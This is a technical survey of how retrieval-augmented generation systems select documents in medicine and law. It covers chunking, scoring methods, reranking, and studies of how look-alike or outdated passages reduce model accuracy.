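# Trained Document Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Medicine, Law and Other High-Stakes Domains

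## How a retrieval-augmented system picks what the model reads

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a language model documents looked up for the question it is answering. Without them, the model relies on its parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training. A RAG system searches a collection of texts, such as clinical guidelines, court decisions or company filings, and copies a handful of passages into the model's input. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, write that the method has spread in medicine because guidelines and drug information change often and clinicians want evidence they can check.

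The generator is the language model that writes the answer. The selector is the component, or series of components, that picks which documents the generator reads.

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the method its name. Their retriever, the component that searches the whole collection, covered 21 million Wikipedia passages of 100 words each and passed its best five or ten to the generator during training. Nothing reordered or checked the results in between. The system estimated how probable an answer was given each passage, then added up the estimates, weighting each by the passage's retrieval probability:

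p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage)

Most later systems drop the sum and paste all the chosen passages into one input. One of the 2020 experiments is still directly relevant to medicine and law because it shows that new documents can update a system's answers without retraining, and that old documents can make them out of date. The researchers listed 82 world leadership posts whose holders changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and ran the same model with a Wikipedia index (the searchable store of passages) from each date. With the matching index, the model named the right person 70% of the time for 2016 leaders and 68% for 2018 leaders. With the other year's index, accuracy fell to 12% and 4%.

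### What makes a domain high-stakes

Errors in medicine, law and finance can cause serious harm. Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, call medical question answering high-stakes because even small factual mistakes can lead to harmful decisions. The documents in these fields are also hard to search.

Rules in high-stakes domains such as medicine and law depend on exact conditions. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput et al., 2026) converts a clinical reference work, *BMJ Best Practice*, into decision trees. One tree covers atrial fibrillation, a disorder that makes the heartbeat irregular. On one branch, an unstable patient needs an electric shock to restore the rhythm. On another, a stable outpatient gets drugs to control the heart rate, an anticoagulant (a drug that prevents blood clots)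 and help with risk factors. A search for "atrial fibrillation treatment" matches both branches.

The rules also vary by date and place. Editors revised 283 of the reference work's US topics between December 2025 and September 2026, and 140 of the revisions contained substantive clinical changes. For 82 topics, the team also had an international edition whose recommendations differ from the American ones. Lawyers likewise need the version of a statute that was in force where and when the events took place, and financial analysts need the filing for the right year.

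A passage has to be both relevant, meaning that it contains information that supports a correct answer to the question, and applicable, meaning that it is valid for the particular patient or client, place and date. Similarity scores mostly track topic and wording, so an inapplicable passage can still score highly.

### Cutting documents into passages

Before anyone asks a question, the system's builders cut the collection into passages, usually a few hundred words long, which the retriever indexes and returns as units. In *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025) did this for the guidelines of NICE, the British body that sets standards for clinical care. They split 300 guidelines, averaging 9,611 words each, at their headings. They then divided any piece above 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and merged pieces below 200 with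 their neighbours, which produced 10,195 passages.

Splitting a document in the wrong place can cause errors that later stages cannot easily fix. Lin and Du (2026), in *From PDF to Evidence*, point out that a split through a dosing table can put a dose in one passage and the column header needed to interpret it in another. They tested several ways of splitting documents on 26 clinical guidelines and 199 questions. Fixed blocks of 500 characters put the right page among the top five results for 80% of questions, compared with 88% for units that followed the document's structure, with headers attached to each table row. Indexing whole pages reached 89% but gave the generator nearly four times as much text. The structured units did best on tables. On questions about running text, they located the exact source element less often than plain paragraphs did, because they combined several paragraphs.

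### Scoring passages against the question

Next, an embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred to a few thousand numbers. Training arranges these vectors so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. When a question arrives, the system converts it into a vector of the same length and compares it with the stored ones. The simplest comparison is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results:

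q · p = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ

Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of the two vectors, so that only their directions count:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ × ‖p‖)

If the query vector is q = (3, 4) and a passage vector is p = (4, 3), their dot product is 24. Both vectors have length 5, so their cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. Doubling p doubles the dot product to 48 but leaves the cosine at 0.96. If all vectors have length 1, the two measures are identical. The system ranks the passages by score and selects the k highest, called the top-k. A basic system sends these directly to the generator.

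Three ways of scoring a passage are common. Word-matching search counts how often the question's words appear in the passage and gives rare words more weight, usually with a formula called BM25. Two-encoder search converts the question and the passage into vectors separately, then compares the vectors. A cross-encoder takes the question and one passage as a single input and outputs a score for the pair.

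BM25 adds up a term for each word of the question:

IDF × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L / A))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, L is the passage's length and A is the average passage length in the collection. The constant k₁ makes each repetition of a word count for less than the one before, and b controls the penalty for long passages. IDF measures the word's rarity and equals log((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5) + 1), where n of the N passages contain the word. Among the 10,195 NICE passages, a drug name found in ten of them would get a weight of about 6.9, and a word found in 5,000 of them about 0.7. This weighting suits medicine, where a rare drug name often identifies a passage's topic.

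BM25 fails when the question and the passage use different words. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*, whose answer is in a passage about the "villain Sauron". The paper's model used one neural network for questions and another for passages, and compared their outputs by dot product. On a set of real Google queries, its top 20 results contained the answer for 78.4% of questions, against 59.1% with BM25. BM25 did better, 68.8% to 63.2%, on a set of questions written by people who had the passage in front of them and reused its words.

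Because each method finds passages that the other misses, many systems run both and merge the lists. Nourbakhsh and colleagues' hybrid, for instance, gives each passage 1/(60 + rank) from each list and adds the two values. Lewis and colleagues also combined word matching with vectors to search the NICE guidelines. Over 7,901 test queries, their system ranked the right passage first 81% of the time and placed it in the top ten 99.1% of the time. These results are strong, but the collection was fairly easy to search. All the documents came from one national body on a single day, so the retriever did not have to distinguish British rules from American ones or current editions from earlier ones.

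### Reranking, filtering and the prompt

A two-encoder model is fast because the system can compute every passage vector in advance. However, this means the model compresses each passage before the question is available, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the resulting comparison as shallow. A cross-encoder can relate individual words of the question to individual words of the passage, but it needs a full run of the network for every question-passage pair, which makes it too slow for searching millions of passages.

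The usual compromise has two stages. In Nogueira and Cho's *Passage Re-ranking with BERT* (2019), BM25 fetches about a thousand candidates, a cross-encoder reorders them, and the best ten or fifty go on to the answering stage. A component that reorders candidates this way is called a reranker. On a large set of web-search questions, theirs raised the standard ranking score from 16.5 to 35.8 out of 100.

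Gains over a modern retriever can be much smaller. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) compared five strategies on 250 biomedical questions, using the same generator and embedding model throughout. Reranking 30 candidates and keeping ten raised precision, the share of retrieved text that was relevant, from 0.809 to 0.852. Recall, the share of necessary evidence that was retrieved, fell from 0.887 to 0.852. Averaged over four measures, the reranker led by 0.827 to 0.822, a difference too small to mean much with 250 questions. The reranker was a general one trained on web searches, so the comparison doesn't show what training on medical look-alikes would add.

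Some systems put a filter after the reranker to keep or discard each candidate passage, so the number of passages can vary from question to question and can be zero. The remaining passages go into the prompt, the text that the generator receives. Bal and Puhan number the passages in their prompt and instruct the model to answer only from them, cite them, and use a set phrase when the evidence is insufficient. Such instructions discourage fabrication, but they also make a bad selection more harmful, because a model that follows them has to ignore any correct knowledge of its own.

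### One question, four candidates

An invented example, with invented scores, shows how these stages can go wrong. A doctor asks which anticoagulant dose suits a 78-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation and severe kidney disease. Suppose the collection holds the current guideline, which recommends a reduced dose for such patients, and the previous edition, which recommended a different one. It also holds the current guideline's section for patients with healthy kidneys, and the record of a similar past patient who also had a mechanical heart valve and needed a different drug.

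| Candidate passage | Two-encoder score | Reranker score | Applicable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of a similar past patient | 0.91 | 0.74 | No |
| Previous edition, severe kidney disease | 0.88 | 0.95 | No |
| Current edition, severe kidney disease | 0.86 | 0.93 | Yes |
| Current edition, healthy kidneys | 0.84 | 0.31 | No |

The retriever ranks the past case first because it resembles the question. Both describe one elderly woman with the same two diagnoses. If the system takes only the top two documents, the generator receives the past case and the old edition but not the rule that applies.

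The reranker does better because it detects the mismatch between severe kidney disease and healthy kidneys, which is clear when the two texts are read together, and it ranks the past case lower. But the two editions use nearly the same words, and nothing in the old passage marks it as superseded, so the old dose now ranks first and the new dose second. A filter that keeps everything scoring above 0.5 would keep both doses and the past case.

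The three inapplicable passages are distractors, meaning that they resemble the question but do not help answer it, and may mislead the generator. Removing them takes different kinds of knowledge. A simple rule can discard the old edition if the collection records which editions are in force. No such rule covers the heart valve, which matters only because it affects the choice of drug.

### Where training can act

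Developers can train three parts of this pipeline. They can train the retriever to place the current kidney section closer to the question and its look-alikes farther away, a reranker or filter to score the look-alikes low, or the generator to disregard any that get through. If training changes the retriever's passage encoder, the system must recompute every stored vector. Lewis and colleagues avoided this in 2020 by training only the question encoder and the generator.

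Retrievers usually learn from search data, where a good passage is one that contains the answer. Zhou and Chen (2025) argue in *OpenRAG* that this is not quite the same as a passage that helps a generator. They gave the same language model the top passage from each of eight retrievers in turn. On the Google queries, the model answered 43.2% of the questions correctly with the best single retriever, but at least one of the eight passages led to a correct answer for 77.6% of them. This gap overstates what a perfect selector could gain, because eight attempts leave more room for lucky guesses than one, but it is still wide.

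### When the model does its own searching

Many current systems can repeat this sequence, with the language model acting as an agent that writes its own search queries, looks at the results, and decides whether to search again. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Esfandiarpoor, Osmulski and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent, built at NVIDIA, which can call an ordinary two-encoder retriever any number of times before submitting a final ranked list. Across two benchmarks of difficult searches, it averaged 8.7 points more than the same retriever used once, on a 100-point measure of ranking quality. It also took 107 seconds per query instead of 0.67, and read about 764,000 tokens.

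The search tool can be very simple. In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) had agents answer 116 questions about long conversation histories using either vector search or grep, a tool that finds exact text patterns. When results went directly into the model's input, grep did better in all ten combinations of model and software. When results went into files that the model had to open, vector search did better in half of the combinations. Facts from a conversation may be unusually easy to find by exact wording, so these results may not carry over to guidelines or case law.

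In other systems, the model picks from a list of titles. Bergamaschi and colleagues gave Google's Gemini models a patient description and the titles of 354 guideline documents, and let them choose up to five. The strongest model's choices included the right document 97.3% of the time for treatment questions, where the diagnosis is usually known or suspected, and 56.1% of the time when the task was to work out what the patient might have.

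In all these designs, some component still has to choose what the generator reads, and the choice can fail in the same ways. Choosing by title is also imprecise. In the invented example, the same guideline contains the rules for severe kidney disease and for healthy kidneys, so a model that picks the right title brings in both. Bergamaschi and colleagues saw the effect in their tests, where every model followed the guidelines more closely when given a condensed excerpt than when given the full document.

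## How look-alike documents mislead the model

A distractor can turn a correct answer into a wrong one even when the prompt also contains the passage with the right answer. Researchers measure this by keeping the question fixed and changing the text around it, and most find that passages on the question's topic do more harm than unrelated text. Depending on the model, look-alikes reduce accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to more than half.

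### From stray sentences to look-alike passages

Early evidence came from arithmetic. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, took 100 school maths problems that language models could solve and added one irrelevant sentence to each. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, Claire will be 20 in two years, and the question asks for Jessica's age. The added sentence compares the age of Claire's father twenty years ago with Jessica's. The answer is 24 either way. OpenAI's models of the time solved every altered version of at most 18% of the problems they had solved in their original form, a strict measure because one error on any version counted as failure. Accuracy depended on how much wording the added sentence shared with the problem, but the size of the numbers in it made little difference. Telling the model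 that it could ignore irrelevant information helped.

Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024) extended the test to retrieval in *The Power of Noise*, using 10,000 Google queries. They gave the generator the correct passage, then added distractors, which were the retriever's highest-scoring passages that lacked the answer. For a question about the colour of Napoleon's horse, a distractor might describe the colour of Joséphine de Beauharnais's horse. With the correct passage alone, the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 answered 56.4% of the questions correctly. Adding one distractor lowered this to 42.8%, and adding 18 lowered it to 37.8%. Without any passages, the model answered 11.2% correctly.

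In these tests the correct passage came directly before the question, which was the best position. With 18 distractors, accuracy fell to 23.5% when the correct passage was first in the list, farthest from the question, and to 18.0% when it was in the middle. A system that lists passages from best to worst and puts the question last therefore puts its best passage in a poor position, at least for a model like this one.

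When the researchers replaced the look-alikes with 14 random passages from Wikipedia, Llama 2's accuracy rose from 56.4% to 58.6%. The accuracy of another model, MPT, rose from 21.5% to 29.3% with four random passages. The researchers suggested that a good prompt might combine a few retrieved passages with random ones. However, Llama 2 benefited only when the correct passage was next to the question. In the other two positions, 18 random passages cut its accuracy to 34.7% and 29.8%.

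### What became of the random-passage finding

The benefit of random passages came mostly from the experimental setup. The original experiment asked the model for an answer of at most five tokens, told it to output a refusal code if no document contained the answer, and cut off every response after 15 tokens. *The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the finding under these conditions, then switched to each model's normal chat format, allowed responses of up to 100 tokens, and dropped the refusal code and the five-token limit.

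The difference is clearest for Llama 3. Under the original prompt, it answered 14.6% of the questions when given only the correct passage and 67.9% when given 14 random passages as well. The first figure was low because of a formatting failure, in which the model often produced blank placeholders instead of an answer. Under the revised prompt, the two figures were 87.0% and 85.1%. All five models tested this way scored about the same or slightly lower with the 14 random passages. Under a second revised prompt, one of the five, Qwen2.5, still gained about two points from the random passages. Developers therefore have little reason to pad a prompt with random text.

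Mazuryk and colleagues also reproduced the harm from look-alikes, with almost the same numbers as the original study. But they did so only with the old prompt and the two older models, so their work doesn't show how much of that harm the prompt caused. Later experiments with newer models help answer this.

A related passage can sometimes help even though it lacks the answer. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 tended to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with "love" or "football". When a sentence stating that the primary language of Russia is Russian came first, the top completions changed to "Spanish" and similar words, because the added sentence made clear what kind of answer was wanted. A doctor's or lawyer's full question usually makes that clear already, so the benefit is probably smaller in those settings.

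A related passage does harm when it links the subject of the question to a wrong answer. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *How Easily do Irrelevant Inputs Skew the Responses of Large Language Models?*, created three grades of irrelevant passage for questions such as where the basketball player Julius Erving was born (New York City). The unrelated passage described another man who lived in Baltimore. The partly related one joined a piece of Erving's biography to a description of Baltimore. The related one, written by GPT-4 Turbo, recounted a memorable game Erving played in Baltimore. The researchers recorded each model's answer without documents, then counted how often it changed that answer when given a passage. Models changed their answers more often when the passage was more closely related to the question, and additional passages made them easier to distract. None of these passages states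 that Erving was born in Baltimore, so a text can mislead a model without containing a false statement.

### Measuring how distracting a passage is

Most of this work sorts passages into two or three kinds. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, instead gave each irrelevant passage a score. They show a model one question and one passage, and instruct it to answer from the passage or to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage does not contain an answer. Because the passage is irrelevant, abstaining is always the right response. The distracting effect (DE) is the probability that the model does anything else:

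DE = 1 − p(model abstains | question, passage)

A passage that leads the model to abstain with probability 0.9 has a DE of 0.1. The score takes little compute because the model only has to process the prompt and assign a probability to one fixed response.

A passage can also score high because the model already knows the answer and gives it despite the instruction. Suppose two passages score 0.9 and 0.7 on a question about a famous person, and two others score 0.5 and 0.1 on a question about an obscure one. The 0.7 passage is not necessarily more misleading than the 0.5 passage, because the model's own knowledge may have raised both scores for the famous person. That knowledge should affect all passages for the same question similarly, so Amiraz and colleagues treat DE as a ranking of the passages for one question.

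They calculated it for seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on about 4,700 questions from four public collections. They used a separate model to help remove any passage that stated or implied the correct answer. The passages ranked similarly across the seven models, which suggests that much of the effect comes from the passage itself.

For every retrieval method, irrelevant passages near the top of the search results were more distracting than those lower down. When a cross-encoder reranked the retriever's top 20, the irrelevant passages in the new top five had a higher average DE than those in the retriever's original top five. This is probably because a passage without the answer can score high only if it closely resembles one that contains it, and the generator responds to the same resemblance. These averages cover only irrelevant passages. Reranking also moves relevant passages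 up, so it can still improve the final answers.

The team also asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write four types of distractors: passages that discussed a related topic, described a hypothetical case, stated a wrong answer only to deny it, or stated a wrong answer as a possibility. The last type was the most distracting on average, and passages on a related topic were the least. Top search results after reranking were most often the most distracting source, but for about 48% of questions another method produced a more distracting passage. Guidelines and court judgments contain many statements like those in the written distractors, such as descriptions of a treatment that the guideline rejects or an argument that the court dismissed.

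### Adding a distractor to the correct passage

DE describes what happens when a model sees only an irrelevant passage, but in practice the correct passage is often there too. Amiraz and colleagues therefore paired the correct passage with either a weak distractor (DE below 0.2) or a hard one (DE above 0.8), tested both orders, and averaged the results. The table shows accuracy on Google queries.

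| Model | Correct passage only | With weak distractor | With hard distractor | Points lost to hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6% | 80.1% | 73.9% | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1% | 80.1% | 75.2% | 5.9 |
| Falcon 3 3B | 78.5% | 74.1% | 67.1% | 11.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 84.1% | 81.5% | 73.3% | 10.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 80.9% | 75.5% | 69.4% | 11.5 |
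| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.4% | 80.4% | 73.7% | 8.7 |

One hard distractor lowered scores by about 6 to 11 points. Within each model family, the larger model lost less, but going from 8 to 70 billion parameters reduced the loss by less than one point. The fixed cut-offs do not fit well with treating DE as a ranking. Some passages may count as hard only because the model knew the answer. Those passages would do little damage here, so the true loss from a misleading passage could be larger.

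In one example from the paper, the question is which film features the song "On the Road Again". The correct passage names *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distractor says many people believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, and states twice that this is a misconception. Given both passages, Falcon 3 3B answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. The distractor had a DE of 1.00 for that model and 0.04 for Llama 3.3 70B. Fewer passages may therefore be hard for larger models, but the table cannot show this.

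### Training on the most distracting passages

Amiraz and colleagues then used their distractors to fine-tune two Llama models, that is, to train them further on new examples. Each example paired one of 800 Google queries with five passages. One training set used the retriever's top five, and another used the top five after reranking. A third, the hard set, used the most distracting passages from all their methods. Half of its examples included one relevant passage among the five, and the rest contained only distractors. The next table compares the original Llama 3.1 8B with the versions trained on reranked and on hard passages, with separate results for test questions whose five passages included no relevant one and those with at least one.

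| Test questions | None relevant: original | None relevant: reranked set | None relevant: hard set | Relevant present: original | Relevant present: reranked set | Relevant present: hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google queries | 12.8% | 19.9% | 32.0% | 56.7% | 63.2% | 59.8% |
| PopQA | 8.7% | 18.0% | 21.6% | 61.3% | 75.1% | 71.2% |
| TriviaQA | 39.8% | 58.4% | 68.9% | 86.4% | 87.5% | 87.0% |
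| WebQuestions | 19.0% | 30.4% | 36.8% | 53.8% | 59.6% | 59.7% |

Training on hard passages helped most when no passage was relevant, with gains of 3.6 to 12.1 points over the reranked set. When a relevant passage was present, the 8B model scored 3.4 and 3.9 points lower than with the reranked set on two collections and about the same on the other two. Its overall accuracy was higher on three collections and 0.8 points lower on PopQA. The 3B model's overall accuracy was higher on all four.

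The large gains came from questions that the model could answer only from its parametric knowledge. This is plainly an improvement for trivia, but less clearly one in a clinic or law office, where the user gets an answer that none of the retrieved documents supports. When the Google queries had no relevant passage, 68% of the trained model's answers were still wrong. A system that can detect that no retrieved passage is relevant might do better to decline to answer.

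### Reasoning models

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, so they might notice that a document does not apply. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested seven of them on 11 sets of questions covering retrieval, reasoning, model behaviour and software tool use. Each question appeared in four versions: with nothing added, with a random document, with an unrelated chat history, and with a look-alike document that a language model had written for that question. The team removed additions that might help with the answer, which left 2,766 questions per version.

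The paper reports losses of up to 80%. The largest loss was for the weakest model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama trained on outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and it is so large partly because the researchers averaged the scores with the harmonic mean. A single score near zero can pull that mean almost to zero, and this model's score on one tool-use test fell to 0.8%. The ordinary average of the same 11 scores fell from 48.5% to 26.8%, a loss of 45%.

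The three retrieval sets are the most relevant here. This table gives their ordinary averages.

| Model | Clean | Random document | Look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.0% | 77.0% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.5% | 68.3% | 45.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74.1% | 67.1% | 58.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.1% | 53.7% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.2% | 58.4% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3 30B | 64.8% | 58.1% | 30.6% |
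| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B | 56.3% | 49.4% | 18.4% |

For six of the seven models, the look-alike lowered scores much more than the random document did. A high score on clean questions did not reliably protect a model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best clean score and lost 34 points, as many as Qwen3 30B, while gpt-oss-120b lost 16. On one set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 87.3% to 37.4%. A language model wrote these look-alikes to suit each question, so they may be more misleading than most search results.

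As the distractors became more similar to the question, the models wrote more reasoning but answered less accurately. Longer distractors did not produce longer outputs, which suggests that the extra reasoning was about text that looked relevant. When Lee and colleagues gave the models tools such as a retriever and a calculator, the resulting agents did better than the plain models on clean questions but worse when distractors were added. One explanation the researchers offer is that an early mistake affects the agent's later steps. This matters for the agentic search systems that are replacing single searches.

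Fine-tuning on examples with distractors had worked for Amiraz and colleagues, but it mostly made these models worse. For Qwen3 4B, the harmonic mean with look-alikes fell from 24.6 to 16.7. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, raised it to 31.5 when it rewarded only the final answer, and to 33.4 when it also rewarded picking out the useful information. The two studies are hard to compare directly because one tested short factual questions and the other a much wider range of tasks.

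### Long documents

An extra document also makes the prompt longer, and length alone can lower accuracy. Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of length from that of topic similarity in *MUDDLE*. They asked models 270 questions about 85 long documents (median 28 pages), giving them either the source document alone or the source with two or four others. In one arm, the added documents were on the same topic as the source. In the other, they were look-alikes chosen for different questions, so they had about the same length but usually a different topic. The collection includes financial reports and court filings, which makes it closer to professional work than trivia questions are.

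The effects were small. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini answered 76.3% of the questions correctly from the source alone. With two added documents, it scored 73.7% when they were on topic and 76.7% when they were off topic. With four, it scored 70.7% and 74.8%. The difference between on-topic and off-topic documents was statistically significant when the two-document and four-document results were pooled (p = 0.016). The other two models showed no clear difference. Grok 4.3 dropped from 74.4% to 68.2% with four on-topic documents, but it also dropped to 70.7% with four off-topic ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash stayed between 71.1% and 73.3% throughout.

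Gemini's stability suggests that some newer models handle this kind of distractor well. Gemini was the least accurate of the three models when given only the source, so its stability did not come from better reading overall. The result is limited because Luo and colleagues ran each test once and the on-topic documents were slightly longer than the others. They also rejected any candidate that shared too much wording with the source, which would exclude many of the most dangerous documents in medicine and law, such as an earlier edition of the same guideline.

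### What happens inside the model

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside five open models, the largest with about 8 billion parameters, in *The Intrusion Pathway*. Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every possible token a raw score called a logit. The researchers gave the models unfinished sentences such as "The capital of Germany is" and measured how adding a sentence beforehand changed the logit of the right answer, here "Berlin".

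| Preceding sentence | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

The sentence about computers is more puzzling than the one about Munich because it doesn't offer a competing answer. The team traced part of its effect to a small number of attention heads. An attention head divides a fixed amount of attention among earlier positions in the text and adds the information it collects from them to the position where the model makes its prediction.

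When the irrelevant sentence was present, these heads moved some of their attention to it. They added content related to computers, but this had almost no direct effect on the logit of "Berlin". The logit fell mainly because the heads passed on less information from the question.

This suggests a repair, which is to stop these heads from reading the added text. If a head's output is P + U, where P comes from the added text and U from everything else, and a is the share of attention on the added text, then blocking that text gives:

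new output = U / (1 − a)

With a = 0.4, for example, P disappears and the contribution from the rest of the prompt grows by two-thirds.

The researchers applied this block to about ten heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Averaged over four tasks, it recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors. One task used the arithmetic problems of Shi and colleagues. For another, PubMedQA, which asks about biomedical research, the researchers added irrelevant abstracts to the one with the evidence, and the block recovered 63% of the loss. Blocking the top 20 heads recovered only 30.5% on average, because some of those heads also attend to useful evidence.

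In a separate test, the researchers replaced the model's internal state at the prediction point with the state from a prompt without distractors. This recovered 97.6% of the loss on average. But using this method in practice would require identifying the distractors first, and a system that could do that could remove them from the prompt instead.

This account does not yet fully explain look-alikes. Kukreja and colleagues used unrelated text to identify the heads, but an out-of-date dose is more like the sentence about Munich than the one about computers. They also did not test larger models, so we cannot tell from their work whether stronger models are less affected.

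### Better retrievers let through harder distractors

Training a retriever to reject look-alikes does not remove the problem. Cuconasu and colleagues repeated their test with distractors from ADORE, a retriever trained on hard negatives, which are look-alike passages used as examples of what to reject. These distractors were slightly more harmful than those from their standard retriever. One ADORE distractor lowered Llama 2's accuracy to 40.7%, compared with 42.8% for one from the standard retriever, and four lowered it to 36.3%, compared with 38.0%. The reranking results of Amiraz and colleagues are consistent with this. A better selector removes the passages that are easy to recognise as wrong, so the wrong passages that remain are those that most resemble a correct one.

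A rough calculation with the figures for Llama 3.1 8B shows how much this could matter. On Google queries, the model scored 80.1% with the correct passage and a weak distractor, 73.9% with the correct passage and a hard one, and 12.8% when no passage was relevant. Suppose that a retriever finds the correct passage for 70% of questions and otherwise returns only weak distractors. Expected accuracy is:

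0.70 × 80.1 + 0.30 × 12.8 = 59.9%

If all of a better retriever's distractors were hard, it would have to find the correct passage for about 77% of questions to reach the same accuracy. This estimate uses results from two experiments with different prompts. The true break-even point is probably lower, because real search results contain both weak and hard distractors.

Many improvements easily meet that threshold, including the step from BM25 to the two-encoder model of Karpukhin and colleagues, but smaller ones may not. Bal and Puhan's reranker, for instance, slightly lowered recall. A change like that could make the final answers worse if the remaining distractors were also more misleading. Developers who compare selectors therefore need to test the generator's answers as well as counting the correct passages each selector finds.

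## Similar guidelines and cases that do not apply

In 2025, the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered the threshold for prescribing drugs for mildly raised blood pressure from a 10% ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease to 7.5%. The new guideline therefore recommends medication for a 57-year-old man with a risk of 8.4%, whereas the old one recommends only lifestyle changes.

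Bergamaschi and colleagues use this patient as an example in their tests of Google's Gemini models, and his case shows why similarity is a poor guide to which document applies. Both editions cover the same condition and decision. The figure of 8.4% probably appears in neither, so word matching cannot use it to tell them apart, and an embedding model tends to place passages that differ by one number close together. The answer depends on whether 8.4% is above the threshold, which a similarity score does not check. The new edition introduced a different risk calculator, so a question that names the calculator might retrieve the right passage, but few systems can rely on the question naming it.

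Which guideline applies can also depend on the country. For a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 4.5%, American guidance recommends a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, as it does for all adults aged 40 to 75 with the disease. British guidance offers statins routinely only when the risk is at least 10%. Whether other documents apply depends on the patient's subgroup, whether an earlier treatment has failed, which court gave a ruling, or which company and year a filing covers.

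A passage can also be relevant without being applicable. If a new edition of a guideline repeats the old one's recommendation, the old text still supports the correct answer even though it is no longer in force. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) examined 20 cases in which models had followed guidelines that came out after the models' release, and found that this was partly because some new guidelines had kept earlier recommendations.

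Even a current, local guideline on the right disease may not suit the patient. *Position* (2026), which criticises medical AI for neglecting real treatment outcomes, describes a patient who needed a lower dose of furosemide, a drug that removes excess fluid. The case involved a prescribing cascade, in which doctors treat one drug's side effect with another drug. OpenEvidence, an AI service for clinicians, followed the guidelines and raised the dose. Choosing a better edition of the guidelines would probably not have prevented this error, because the deciding fact was in the patient's prescription history.

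### A test with 436 clinical documents

Bergamaschi and colleagues measured how much these choices matter. Besides the decision trees described earlier, a Gemini model extracted other structured sections, such as lists of tests, from 354 American and 82 international documents. It then used those sections to write patient scenarios, each with the plan that the source document recommends. The main test has 3,200 scenarios, 800 each on diagnosis, tests, treatment and complications.

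Seven Gemini models wrote plans for every scenario. One of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, graded the plans on a four-point scale. Only plans with the top grade count as adherent. Physicians gave the same grade as the model on 178 of 200 sample plans. This figure is probably a little high, because the team tuned the grader on the same 200 plans and the physicians saw an earlier automatic grade before giving their own.

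Scores on this measure also depend on completeness. Nine primary care doctors working without AI scored 50.5% on 200 of the scenarios, mainly because they left out recommended steps. Only 2.0% of their plans contained a major deviation. More than half of the scenarios called for hospital or specialist care.

The researchers compared several ways of supplying documents. In one, the model chose up to five American documents by title and received their full text. In another, it also chose which sections it needed and received only those. In two oracle conditions, the researchers gave the model the correct document or the correct section of it. The table shows adherence for the weakest model, one in the middle and the strongest.

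| Documents supplied | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 74.8% | 83.1% |
| Web search results | 71.9% | 77.0% | 83.4% |
| Full documents chosen by the model | 73.2% | 82.1% | 88.9% |
| Sections chosen by the model | 78.5% | 86.2% | 91.3% |
| Correct full document | 77.5% | 87.0% | 92.4% |
| Correct section | 86.1% | 93.0% | 96.2% |

Short sections worked better than full documents, whether the model or the researchers chose the sections. The weakest model did slightly better with sections it chose itself than with the full text of the correct document, even though some of its choices were wrong.

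Part of this advantage comes from how the team built the test. The scenarios and the expected plans came from the same structured sections that the models received as excerpts, so an excerpt was closer to an answer key than a summary would be in practice.

The errors suggest that the rest of the advantage is real. The strongest model misapplied a rule about subgroups, cut-offs or contraindications in 1.99% of its plans with the full correct document, compared with 0.82% with the excerpt. One patient, for example, had back pain and measurable weakness in the foot, which calls for an immediate MRI scan. The model ordered the scan in most runs with the excerpt, but with the full document it usually postponed or declined the scan because it applied the rule for uncomplicated back pain of less than six weeks. This resembles the distracting effect, except that the misleading text came from the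 correct document.

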